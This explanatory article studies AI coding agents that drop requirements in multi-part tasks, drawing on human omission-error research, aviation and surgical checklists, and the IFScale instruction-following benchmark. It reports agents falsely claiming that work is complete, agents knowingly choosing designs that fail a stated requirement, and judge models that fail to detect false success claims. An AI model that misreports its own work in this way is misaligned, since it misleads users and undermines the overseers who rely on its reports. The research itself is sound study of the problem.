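# Dropped requirements in multi-part agent tasks declared complete

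## What a dropped requirement is and how it is counted

A requirement is one separately checkable thing that a request asks for. Papers also call it an instruction, a constraint or a rule. A requirement is dropped when an AI agent stops without having done any effective work on it. In the troublesome cases, the agent also reports that the task is finished. The problem occurs in requests with many parts, and researchers have studied it mostly in software work, where agents now edit code for hours while nobody watches each step.

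Take an invented case. A developer at an online shop sends a coding agent this request:

1. Change the function `shipping_cost` so that it takes the destination country as well as the weight.
2. Update the checkout page, which calls the function.
3. Update the invoice generator, which calls it too.
4. Return an error for any country the shop does not ship to.
5. Add a test for a parcel to Canada.
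6. Correct the function's entry in the documentation.
7. Leave the file `legacy_rates.py` as it is.
8. When all of that is finished, add a line to the changelog.

The agent rewrites the function, including the new error, and edits the checkout page. It also edits the invoice generator, but passes the customer's billing country where the function needs the delivery country, so the invoice for a gift sent abroad shows the wrong charge. It writes and runs the Canadian test, which passes. It leaves `legacy_rates.py` alone. It never opens the documentation or the changelog. In its last message, it says that shipping costs now depend on the destination and that all the requested changes are in place.

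That run satisfies five of the eight requirements (1, 2, 4, 5 and 7) but ends with a false completion claim. A completion claim is the agent's own statement or stop signal that the task is finished. The changelog line is a deferred requirement, which the agent can carry out only later in the work. Both untouched items are also in the second half of the list. One run isn't enough to show a pattern, but if late items did worse than early ones over many runs, that would be a position effect, meaning that success depends on where a requirement is in the list. A position effect that favours early items is called a primacy effect.

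### How an agent works and when it stops

An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program on the user's machine sends the model a prompt containing the request, standing instructions and a list of tools, such as a shell for running commands. The model returns either a tool call or a message for the user. After a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The program around the model is called the scaffold, or harness, and it supplies the tools, prompts, memory and stopping rules.

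The prompt grows with every round, but every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one query. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the scaffold frees space by replacing the earlier conversation with a shorter summary, a step called compaction.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) lists four ways a run of the open-source agent OpenDev can end: the model replies without calling a tool, calls a special completion tool, runs out of allowed error recoveries, or reaches the maximum number of rounds. None of these involves comparing the work with the request. OpenDev does keep a run open while its task list has incomplete items, but the agent itself maintains that list, so a requested changelog line that it never added would not keep the run open.

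An agent's closing message may not match the state of the files. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run (the full record of messages and tool calls, also called the trajectory) from its outcome. For example, a booking agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine recent models chains of large programming jobs, which they call steps, and classified the final reports. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported completion and named no failing check or missing requirement. In another 26%, it named specific gaps but stopped anyway. Time pressure explains little of this, since only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the limit. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports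 by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 reports from real users' development sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them.

### Omission, failed attempt and refusal

In the shop example, the documentation and the changelog are dropped requirements. The invoice generator is a failed attempt, a requirement the agent worked on but did not satisfy. The difference affects the remedy, because a reminder might well have prompted the agent to work on the documentation, whereas the agent was already working on the invoice generator and got it wrong. Because the definition includes the word "effective", an agent that read the documentation page and moved on would still have dropped requirement 6.

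A requirement that the agent satisfies and later breaks does not count as dropped. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, kept retesting features as users asked for more, and 11.4% of the requirements that had once passed failed a later check.

Suppose next that the shop's mobile app also calls `shipping_cost` and now crashes. A careful engineer might have searched for other callers, but the request never mentioned the app. Keeping the app working was an unstated requirement, and counting it as dropped would blame the agent for a gap in the request. Benchmarks can make this mistake. Anthropic gives the example of tasks that ask for a script without naming a file path, when the tests look for it at a specific path.

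A refusal also leaves work undone, but the agent tells the user. For example, the agent might have replied that it left the documentation alone because another team owns the page. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites, includes short runs that look like early abandonment but are explicit refusals or requests for clarification. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. An agent had to write a function that repaired the failed fields of a record and preserved the good ones. It considered a design that met the requirement, but rejected it because some error messages would disappear. It knowingly built something else, which failed two of 69 tests. This is a failed attempt because the agent worked on the requirement, but it differs from an ordinary bug because the agent chose not to meet the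 requirement.

### Two scores for the same run

Per-requirement success is the share of individual requirements satisfied, averaged over tasks. Joint success is the share of tasks in which every requirement is satisfied. The shop run scores 5/8, or 62.5%, on per-requirement success and zero on joint success. A reader would take 62.5% to mean the job was mostly finished but might take zero to mean none of it was done.

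The score also depends on the method of averaging. If an agent satisfies five of eight requirements in one task and both requirements in a second, the average of the two task scores is 81.25%, but the agent satisfied only seven of the ten requirements, or 70%. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark of instruction following, reports the pooled figure as its constraint success rate, which gives more weight to requests with more requirements. Its instruction success rate is joint success, the share of tasks in which every requirement is satisfied, which is 50% here.

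The gap is just as wide in published results. The best model that Zeng and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of steps but solved only 18.5% of whole tasks. Each step is a request for several hours' work and passes only if every check passes, so the 56.8% is itself a joint score over the checks within each step. Joint success also tends to fall as a list grows, even when the agent handles each item as well as before.

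Per-requirement success also has a weakness, because it can give an agent credit for doing nothing. An agent that stopped immediately would have met requirement 7 by leaving `legacy_rates.py` untouched, earning one point out of eight. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure this effect by scoring 12 models rule by rule, then looking separately at rules that go against models' default behavior. Every model did worse on those rules, by 5.81 percentage points on average. Failures were also concentrated on rules that demand action, which are the rules an agent can drop.

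Neither score separates omission from bad work. Had the agent never opened the invoice generator, both numbers would be the same.

### Points at which a requirement can be lost

The documentation edit could have gone missing at any of five points:

- Never registered: the agent's plan and reasoning contain no trace of the edit.
- Registered but not acted on: the plan includes the edit, and the agent stops without making it.
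- Lost in a summary or handoff: the edit is absent from the summary that replaces the conversation, or from the instructions that pass to another agent or session.
- Wrongly marked done: the agent's to-do list, its list of work items with a status for each, shows the edit as complete although the page has not changed.
- Missed in the final check: the agent reviews its work before stopping and does not compare the documentation with the request.

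One omission can pass through several of these. An edit that the agent never registered will usually escape the final check as well.

One way to check whether an agent has registered a requirement is to ask it. *SWE-Clar* (2026), which tests how well agents draw out what a client wants, pairs each of 512 requirements with a question and with tests of the code. When models answered the question correctly, their code passed 86.3 to 91.3% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 33.9 to 68.4% when they answered wrongly. Knowing the requirement clearly helps but doesn't guarantee working code, since 6.1 to 7.8% of all requirements had a correct answer and failing code. The question is also an imperfect check, because the code often passed even after a wrong answer.

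The step from plan to action is harder to measure. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) broke programming tasks into sub-goals and had a model score first the agent's written plan and then each version of its code. For almost all agents, coverage of the sub-goals fell between the plan and the first version of the code. Some of that drop is real omission, but the authors also suspect that the model scored plans more leniently than code.

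Requirements can also be lost when one agent hands work to another. In many systems, an agent called an orchestrator divides the work and passes parts of it to subagents. In OpenDev, as Bui describes it, a subagent starts with no message history and returns only a summary. If the orchestrator's instructions leave out the documentation, the subagent has no earlier conversation in which to find it. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes insufficient context, where the model's input lacks the information, from context miss, where the model overlooks information in its input.

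*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) includes an example from a real session of work wrongly marked done. A developer asked the agent to recheck a job item by item. The agent confirmed that all 10 tasks were in place, but the developer's next message was an error about a missing database column. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that converted one form to a dropdown, passed a build and announced "All changes are in place", while separate controls for adding and editing entries on the same page still used text boxes.

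Final checks fail mainly because they don't cover every requirement. Zeng and colleagues observed that agents typically stop once the public tests or their own tests pass. An agent's own tests are based on its reading of the request. In the shop example, the Canadian test doesn't check the invoices or documentation. *FeatureArc* (2026) measures coverage by labelling whether an agent's checks exercise all the acceptance criteria, some of them, only implementation details, or no behaviour.

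### Telling omission from bad work

Most coding benchmarks grade with tests hidden from the agent. Suppose one such test prints an invoice for a gift sent abroad, and it fails on the shop run. It would fail in the same way if the agent had never touched the invoice generator, so the result alone cannot distinguish a failed attempt from a dropped requirement.

Many published failure counts do not separate dropped requirements from badly implemented ones. *Pairing Matters* (2026) sorts 1,100 unsuccessful runs into five types. One of them, "wrong or incomplete fix", covers finished repairs that touch at least one of the right files but still fail the tests, whether they missed a requirement or implemented it badly. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) notes that its baseline result cannot separate missing requirements from weak implementation. To distinguish them, it varies how much of the specification the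 agent receives.

A program check can settle some cases with little effort. Comparing the files before and after the shop run proves that the documentation page did not change, so requirement 6 was dropped. A change to the page would not prove that the requirement was met, because the edit might have corrected only a comma. Many requirements cannot be checked by a program at all. In the study by Huang and colleagues, program checks covered 13.3% of verdicts, and nearly all the rest involved a judge model, which is a language model that reads the evidence and gives a verdict.

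Judge models can be used to identify causes of failure that a test cannot. In an audit of 287 failed runs, Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label the failures. About a third of the labels were "forgotten requirement", meaning that the agent never implemented something the user had asked for earlier, and about another third were technical bugs. This is close to a direct count of dropped requirements, but the figures are shares of labels rather than runs, since one run could receive several labels, and their accuracy depends on the judge.

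*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five judge models on simulated customer-service runs in which the agent had either succeeded or falsely claimed success. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, no judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges gave credit for confident closing language. Those models are now old, and they were asked a broad question. With the newer GPT-6 Astra, Yang and colleagues caught 59.71% of unfaithful claims by asking the model to find them, and 86.98% with a structured procedure that compared each claim with the record of the work. Identifying the cause of a failure is harder than spotting a false claim. The best unaided judge that Bi and colleagues tried at this, GPT-5.1, was 18.15% accurate. A rubric that scores omissions directly may help. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) has one,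 with separate scores for items such as unused tools and an incomplete sequence of plan, code, test and summary.

People who read an agent's trace seem to be good at telling omissions from inadequate changes. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), two raters classified 29 traces of agents repairing code, with separate categories for the two. They disagreed on some traces, but never with one choosing omission and the other inadequate change. The sample is small, and reading traces is slow. A faster compromise is to use file comparisons to find the requirements whose files never changed, and have people read the traces only for the others.

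## Skipped steps in human work: photocopiers, cockpits and operating theatres

People drop requirements too, and psychologists have studied which ones for decades. In a standard example, someone photocopies a ten-page document, collects the copies and leaves the last original under the lid. James Reason's *Combating omission errors through task analysis and good reminders* (2002) argues that the steps people will leave out are predictable. In one of his studies, which Albert summarised for the same journal, 95 people rated 15 possible omissions in photocopying. They rated leaving the last original behind as the most common, as Reason had predicted from the features of that step. The study did not count how often people actually left pages in machines.

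A person copying a ten-page document has to take each page off the glass to make room for the next, but no next page prompts them to remove the tenth. By then the copies they wanted are in the tray, and the lid hides the original.

Almeida and Binder (2004), in *Armadilhas cognitivas*, a Brazilian study of workplace accidents, list eight conditions from Reason's work that make a step easier to omit:

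- The worker has to hold a lot of information in mind.
- The step is hard to see or vaguely specified.
- The signal for it is weak or ambiguous.
- It has no functional link to the step before it.
- It comes after the worker has achieved the main goal.
- It repeats an earlier step.
- It departs from the usual routine.
- It follows an unexpected interruption.

A step is at greater risk when it meets more of these conditions. The changelog line in the shop example meets several. It comes after the code works, nothing in the code leads to it, and no error appears if it is missing.

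Almeida and Binder applied the list to three accidents. In the first, a worker on a building site stepped out of a lift and did not close its door by hand. The lift moved off, the open door struck the platform he was walking on, and he fell 40 metres to his death. His employer blamed him, but opening a door does not prompt a person to close it, and only very old lifts have doors that need closing by hand. They found at least four of the conditions in each accident. This supports the list less than it may seem to, because they chose accidents in which someone had omitted a step and did not check how often the conditions occur in steps that people remember.

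In the second accident, the worker may have skipped a step deliberately rather than forgotten it. He was removing part of a lathe and did not insert a pipe that would have held the part in place, and it fell on his hand. The pipes, which came in various diameters, were about 20 metres away, and workers told the investigators that they often worked without them. A reminder does little for someone who skips a step to avoid the walk.

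*The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of Reason's book *The Human Contribution* (2008), distinguishes four stages at which an omission can start. A person can disregard the step while planning, forget the intention, leave the step out while carrying out the plan, or fail to notice the gap when checking progress. Reason says omissions are the most frequent type of error because they can start in so many places. These stages correspond closely to the points where an agent can lose a requirement, although a person has no exact equivalent of a handoff summary.

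Reason's remedy was to divide a task into steps, look for the risky ones and attach a reminder to each. He set five criteria for a good reminder. It should catch attention at the critical moment, be close to the step in time and place, show when and where to act, state what to do, and let the worker check off what is done. When he asked 147 undergraduates how they remembered necessary tasks, they most often named sticky notes, diary entries and lists. A diary entry can state what to do but still not be close enough to the step if the diary is in a bag when the step is due.

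### Steps that come after the main goal

Leaving the last original in a photocopier is a post-completion error, which means omitting a final step after achieving the main goal. Another example is taking cash from a machine and leaving the card. In *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, Byrne and Bovair (1997) proposed that working memory, the limited store that holds whatever a person is using at the moment, explains why people make this error often but not every time.

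They built a computer model in a framework called CAPS, which treats working memory as a fixed supply of activation. A goal influences behaviour only if its activation reaches a threshold. Until the main goal is met, it passes activation to its subgoals. Once it is met, that support ends, and any remaining step has to compete for activation by itself. If other material is using most of the supply, the step falls below the threshold and the person moves on without doing it. The model therefore predicts the error only when memory load is high.

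To test this, Byrne and Bovair used a computer game, the Phaser task, in which players destroy enemy ships by following a fixed procedure. Players must switch on a component called the Tracker before firing and switch it off after destroying the ship. Some players also had to remember letters while they played. According to the summary in *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008), players with high memory capacity and no letters to remember forgot to switch off the Tracker about 15% of the time. Players with low capacity who had letters to remember forgot about 75% of the time. The model predicted this gap, but the game was built to provoke the error, so neither figure is an estimate for ordinary work.

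Later experiments with the same game compared remedies. Chung and Byrne (2008) found that a moving cue just before the Tracker step eliminated the error, while a static cue earlier in the procedure had no reliable effect. Byrne and Davis (2006) tried praise, reports of poor performance and retraining, but none of them did better than practice alone. Changing the procedure so that players had to switch off the Tracker before they could complete the task did eliminate the error. Banks have done something similar with cash machines that read a swiped card without holding it. In the shop example, the equivalent would be a release script that won't run until the changelog has a new line.

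### Interruptions

Byrne and Bovair's account concerns how much a person is holding in mind. Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton's 2002 memory-for-goals model also includes the effect of time. As Li and colleagues describe it, every goal in memory has a level of activation that gradually decays, and the most active goal directs behaviour. To resume an old goal, a person needs a cue that raises its activation. The cue can be external, such as a beep from a ticket machine, or internal, such as the step just completed. In a practised procedure, each step cues the next, which is how people usually remember the final step.

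The model predicts that an interruption just before the final step should make a person more likely to forget that step than an interruption at any other point. If a phone call comes earlier in the job and the person returns to the right place, the second-to-last step still cues the last. If the call comes between those two steps, the cue has faded by the time the person returns.

Li and colleagues tested this with a simulated doughnut machine. Thirty-five students filled orders by operating five compartments in a fixed sequence, reading a report of the doughnuts made, and then clicking a button to clean the machine, which was the post-completion step. Each student completed 11 test orders. In four, the screen switched to an arithmetic task for 75 seconds just before cleaning. In another four, the same interruption came earlier, and the other three had no interruption. Students forgot to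 clean the machine significantly more often when the interruption came just before that step. Some other errors also became more likely right after an interruption, so the effect is not unique to final steps.

The result may not extend to tasks with visible progress, such as painting a wall, where a person returning to the work can see where to continue. In this study, the machine erased the entries and returned to its blank state whenever a student finished with a compartment, so nothing on the screen showed how far the work had got.

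### Intentions that have to wait

People cannot carry out many requirements when they first hear them. Remembering to act on an intention later is called prospective memory. Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel developed the usual laboratory method, in which participants have to remember to do something else while working on an ongoing task, such as rating words. The intention can be event-based, such as pressing a key when a particular word appears, or time-based, such as pressing the key after ten minutes. Time-based intentions are usually harder because nothing appears on the screen at the right moment, so participants have to remember to check the time.

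Sometimes people remember the intention without effort when they see the target word. At other times they have to watch for it, which takes attention away from the ongoing task. In a 2003 study by Rebekah Smith, people who were deciding whether strings of letters were real words answered more slowly when they also had to watch for certain targets, even on trials where no target appeared. A demanding task also leaves less attention for watching.

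Reminders do not always help. Guynn, McDaniel and Einstein (1998), in *Prospective memory*, ran four experiments in which some people received reminders during the delay. The best reminders named both the target event and the intended action, and naming only the event was not enough. This supports two of Reason's criteria, that a reminder should show when to act and what to do.

Real work is less tidy than laboratory tasks, where targets last a few seconds and are easy to recognise. Dismukes (2007), in *Prospective Memory in Aviation and Everyday Settings*, drew on cockpit observations, accident reports and pilots' own accounts of their mistakes. Of 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 in which crew error played a part, five centred on a routine step that the pilots had unintentionally left out. In a separate sample of pilots' reports, pilots forgot to carry out an intention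 in 74 of the 75 clear memory failures and failed to recall information in only one. This sample may exaggerate the difference, because reporting an error gives pilots immunity from prosecution, so they have most reason to report the errors that could get them into trouble.

Dismukes also explains how pilots can forget a routine step when its usual cue is missing. At some airlines, the captain calls for the flaps straight after the engine-start checklist, so finishing that checklist is a strong cue. When there is slush on the taxiway, the crew keeps it off the flaps by waiting until the end of the taxi to set them. The checklist no longer prompts the step, and the pilots may not realise that they now have to remember it deliberately. In another case, an experienced captain landed his private plane with the wheels up. He normally lowered them when the runway passed under his wing, but that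 day he flew straight in and didn't get that cue.

### Northwest Airlines flight 255

On August 16, 1987, a Northwest Airlines jet crashed just after take-off from Detroit, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) gives the probable cause as the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist to make sure that the flaps and slats were extended. These movable wing surfaces give a plane enough lift at low speed.

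The pilots knew the required flap setting, 11 degrees, and had entered it into the take-off computer. Extending the flaps was the first officer's job, and airline procedure allowed him to do it without telling the captain once the plane had left the parking ramp. At about that point, he was listening to a new airport information broadcast. The runway had changed, so he then had to look up whether the plane was light enough for the new one. The NTSB could not establish why he didn't extend the flaps, but it suggests two explanations. He may have put it off because the new runway might need a different setting. Or, because he always extended them early in the taxi, he may have assumed later that he had already done so.

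The taxi checklist was meant to catch such a lapse. Its first item was the flaps, and both pilots had to check the setting and say it aloud. On the cockpit recording, the captain never calls for the checklist and the first officer never asks about it. At 8:36 p.m., someone in the cockpit mentioned the take-off speeds, and three seconds later the captain mentioned the trim. Both are items on the taxi checklist, so the pilots may have been about to start it, or may have thought they were updating a list they had finished. Then the captain asked about the runway and missed a turn, and the crew spent nearly two minutes on other matters. By then the plane had reached a point where crews had normally completed the checklist, and the NTSB believes these pilots thought they had too.

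The order of the checklists made this easier. The crew runs one list when the cabin door closes, another after the last engine starts and another on reaching the runway. The taxi checklist had no fixed trigger, and a crew could run it at any time during the taxi. Until December 1986, eight months before the crash, the final list before take-off had also included the flaps. The airline kept the check on both lists while moving it to the taxi checklist, then removed it from the final list. That left only the flap check on the taxi checklist, which the pilots had to remember to start.

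*McDonnell Douglas DC-9*, an account of the accident by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes one more safeguard, an alarm that should have sounded when the pilots advanced the throttles with the flaps in the wrong position. The alarm had no electrical power, and investigators never established why. A professor testified at the NTSB's hearing that people come to treat a reliable alarm as the main defence and their own vigilance as the backup. Nobody can show that this happened on flight 255, but the pilots' relaxed use of checklists fits the pattern. They came close to following the manual on only one of the four checklists before take-off.

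Two other Northwest first officers who watched the take-off said the flaps were extended, but the flight recorder, the position of the flap handle and damage to the wings all showed they were retracted.

A year later, another crew went through its checklist and still took off without flaps. As Dismukes describes, flight 1141 was waiting in a queue at Dallas-Fort Worth when a controller unexpectedly moved it to the front. In the rush, the flight engineer read out the flaps item and the first officer quickly gave the expected answer, "Fifteen, fifteen, green light", although the flaps were not set. The plane crashed, killing 14 people. Unlike the crew of flight 255, who never made the check, the first officer gave a practised answer that did not depend on the instruments. The equivalent in an agent's to-do list would be an item wrongly marked done.

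### Two studies of surgical checklists

Accident reports show how an omission happened, but not how many omissions checklists prevent. Surgery provides more cases to study. The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The last group includes counting the sponges and instruments, a step that comes after the main goal of the operation has been achieved.

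Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, introduced a checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, including the United States, India and Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The share who received all six of the safety steps the researchers tracked, such as getting antibiotics on time, rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. More than four in ten patients still missed at least one step, even with the checklist in use and researchers recording the results.

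Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied the province-wide adoption of checklists by comparing outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after adoption. Each period included more than 100,000 procedures. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

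Ontario's lower starting risk does not explain the difference. The same proportional fall as in the eight hospitals would have cut Ontario's death rate to about 0.38%. The study was large enough to rule out a fall of that size, because its margin of error allowed for a fall of about a fifth at most.

Part of the explanation may be that the first study overstated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements over the same months would count in the checklist's favour, and staff may have worked more carefully because researchers were collecting data. Ontario's hospitals may also have used the checklist less fully than they reported. They had to publish figures on their use of it, and these were very high, but nobody observed whether teams stopped and talked through the items. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that many teams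 had probably not really used the checklist, and that three months was too short to change how they worked.

How much that matters depends on how the checklist works. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, a study of incident reports, credits the checklist with making the team communicate. If that is right, a nurse who silently ticks every box loses most of the benefit, even though the record is perfect. But neither study randomly assigned hospitals to use the checklist, so the size of its effect remains uncertain.

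### What this predicts for an agent

If agents dropped requirements for the same reasons as people, the changelog line would be the most likely of the eight shop requirements to be dropped. The agent has to remember it through all the other work, and by the time it is due, the code runs and the tests pass. The documentation would come next, since an outdated page causes no error. The checkout page should be fairly safe, because changing the function breaks it and the error serves as a cue. The agent should be more likely to drop the changelog line when the request is longer, or when a long detour, such as an unrelated failing test, comes just before the line is due. A reminder that appears once the tests pass should work better than the same reminder at the start.

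There are good reasons to doubt that all of this applies to agents. The human theories depend on goals that fade or get crowded out of memory, but a model receives the user's request word for word in every round until compaction. An agent also starts each run without memories of earlier runs, so it cannot mistake yesterday's changelog entry for today's. It may still have habits from training, and stopping once the tests pass, which Zeng and colleagues observed in their long programming jobs, looks a lot like one.

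Being able to reread the instructions does not fully protect against skipped steps, though. The pilots of flight 255 could have reread theirs, because crews normally clipped the checklist to the control column in front of them, but nothing prompted them to look at it. The model is in a better position because the request is already part of its input. But that does not guarantee that it checks its work against the request before stopping, and researchers have begun to test language models directly on prospective memory tasks.

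Agents may show a similar pattern for a different reason. In the studies of people, the final step is at risk because of when it comes in the work. A model could instead miss a step because of where it appears in the prompt. The changelog line comes last in both the work and the prompt, so losing it would not show which was responsible. Moving that line to the top of the request, while still asking for it to be done last, would separate the two causes.

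## Hundreds of words to include in one report: the IFScale experiment

Language models also drop requirements when they write a single piece of text without tools or interruptions. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list. Their test, IFScale, lengthened the list from 10 words to 500. The models could use the words in any order, so a word near the end of the list came late in the prompt but didn't have to come late in the work. This helps with the question that the changelog line left open.

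### How the test works

Researchers at Distyl AI built the vocabulary from the annual reports that companies file with US regulators. A model picked out candidate terms, and the researchers removed duplicates, near-synonyms and words outside standard English. They then estimated how hard each remaining word was for a small model to produce and kept the 500 hardest.

Each trial had four steps:

1. A program drew a random sample of words and wrote an instruction to include each one exactly.
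2. The model wrote a professional report with several sections while following the whole list.
3. If the model refused, wrote a bare list of words or produced something that a second model judged incoherent, the program discarded the attempt and tried again.
4. A program searched the report for each exact word, ignoring capitals, and calculated the share that it found.

The list grew in steps of 10 words. Each model wrote five reports at every length, with a new random sample of words each time, for a total of 250 scored reports per model. Since each word is a separate requirement, the score is the share of requirements met.

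The third step makes the task harder because the program would reject a bare list of words, even though such a list would satisfy every instruction. The model therefore has to find a sensible place in the report for each word.

### Three shapes of decline

When given 500 words to include, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 68.9% (68% in the paper's abstract). Its average report left out about 155 of the words. Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three ways scores fell as the list grew, and the table shows two models for each.

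| Model | Decline | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Threshold | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3 (high effort) | Threshold | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Linear | 98.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Linear | 100% | 99.6% | 94.8% | 72.9% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Exponential | 94.0% | 82.8% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
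| Llama 4 Scout | Exponential | 100% | 54.4% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

In threshold decline, the score stays nearly perfect up to 150 words or more, then drops and varies more from one report to the next. The two models that clearly showed this pattern were reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Testing o3 with 100 and 250 words would not have revealed the drop in its score at 500.

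In linear decline, the score falls steadily. The label is approximate, since GPT-4.1 lost less than three points between 10 and 100 words and more than 20 between 100 and 250. In exponential decline, the score drops sharply early and then levels off between 7% and 15%.

### Missing words and altered words

IFScale separates omissions from failed attempts to a limited extent. If a report lacks the required word "strategy", the program counts an omission, unless the report has a word like "strategic", which contains at least the first 80% of the letters in "strategy". The program counts that as an altered word, which is close to a failed attempt because the model was apparently trying to meet the requirement.

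Many models omitted and altered words about equally often when the list was short, but most of their errors were omissions when it was long. Claude Sonnet 4 omitted 0.6 words for every one it altered at 50 words, and about six at 500. Llama 4 Scout had the highest ratio, 34.88 to 1 at 500 words, which works out to roughly 453 missing words and 13 altered ones per report. Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted about 136 and altered about 19.

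The scoring rule may exaggerate these ratios. The paper gives "accountable" in place of "accountability" as an example of an altered word, but the two words share only the first nine of 14 letters, or 64%, so the program would count the change as an omission under the 80% rule. Such miscounts could not turn 453 omissions into a minority, but they could matter for models with lower ratios.

A model may also leave out a word because its report is too short to fit the whole list, and the count of missing words doesn't distinguish this from losing track of the word. When given 500 words to include, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), so it would have had to use a listed word about every three tokens to include them all. The reports by o3 and the smaller o4-mini became noticeably less coherent as the list grew, while most other models' reports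 did not.

### Early words and late words

To measure the effect of position, Jaroslawicz and colleagues split each list into thirds and divided the error rate in the last third by the error rate in the first. A ratio above 1 means the model did worse on late words than on early ones, which is a primacy effect.

Suppose a model receives 150 words to include and misses 4 of the first 50 and 10 of the last 50. Its error rates are 8% and 20%, a ratio of 2.5. If it receives 450 words and misses 90 of the first 150 and 108 of the last 150, its error rates are 60% and 72%. The ratio is then only 1.2, although the gap is still 12 percentage points.

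The ratio started low, peaked for nearly all models at around 150 to 200 words, and then levelled off or fell. Above 300 words, most ratios moved towards a range of 1.0 to 1.5. The researchers conclude that models favour early instructions when the list starts to get too long for them, and fail more evenly across the list when it is much too long. They recommend putting important instructions first, but expect this to help less with very long lists.

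Some of that levelling off is arithmetic, because the two error rates must be close when a model misses nearly every word. Llama 4 Scout included 6.7% of the words when asked for 500. Even if all of them had come from the first third of the list, its ratio would have been only 1.25, and the measured ratio was 1.05. The stronger models missed fewer words, so their two error rates could still differ substantially, and for several models they did. At 500 words, the ratio was 1.78 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.69 for o3.

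The ratio is also unreliable when there are few errors. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 3.33 at 100 words, which suggests a strong primacy effect, but the model missed only about 26 words across all five reports. At 250 words its ratio was 0.49, so it made about twice as many errors on early words as on late ones. This model is an exception to the primacy effect, which the paper calls universal.

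The ratio also does not completely separate a word's place in the prompt from timing. The program did not record where in the report each word appeared. If models tend to work through the list in order, the words they have not yet used when the report ends will be the late ones. And because a word can go anywhere in the report, IFScale cannot measure what happens to a requirement that is due at a fixed point. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found the largest losses for requirements due at the end of the output.

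### The 2026 repeat

The original IFScale scores are now out of date. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), from Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, describes a May 2026 repeat of the test. Three of the original models were still available, and their new scores were within three percentage points of the old ones on short lists and within about 10 points at 500 words.

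Newer models included all 500 words. To find their limits, Arize had to build a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and the models then failed in different ways:

- DeepSeek V4 Pro started leaving words out at about 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000.
- Claude Opus 4.7 often refused to answer, apparently because a safety filter reacted to combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". After Arize removed risky words and retried the refused requests, the model included about half of the words at 5,000.
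- Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000 words. Beyond that, it often spent its whole output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report.
- GPT-5.5 did best, holding about 99% up to 5,000 words apart from one dip at 4,000. On the longest lists, it sometimes began a report and then stopped, with a polite message explaining that the full report would not fit.

A low score on a very long list can therefore mean several things. When GPT-5.5's output includes a message that it has stopped, the user at least knows the report is incomplete. Arize warns that such messages are easy to miss without reading to the end, because they can come after half a report.

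Arize sells tools for checking whether models follow their instructions, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that developers should now worry about this checking. But it published its code and data, and its results for the three old models match the original, so there is little reason to doubt the main finding. The exact limits are less certain because Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 250 scored reports per model in the original experiment. It also published no results by word position, so it is unclear whether newer models still miss more late words than early ones. No academic group seems to have repeated IFScale with 2026 models.

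These results make it unlikely that an agent drops part of the eight-item shop request just because eight is too many. Even in 2025, every model scored at least 92% with 10 words. But including a word is much easier than updating documentation, because the model doesn't have to find a file, work out what should change or wait until another job is finished.

### Other tests of position in a list

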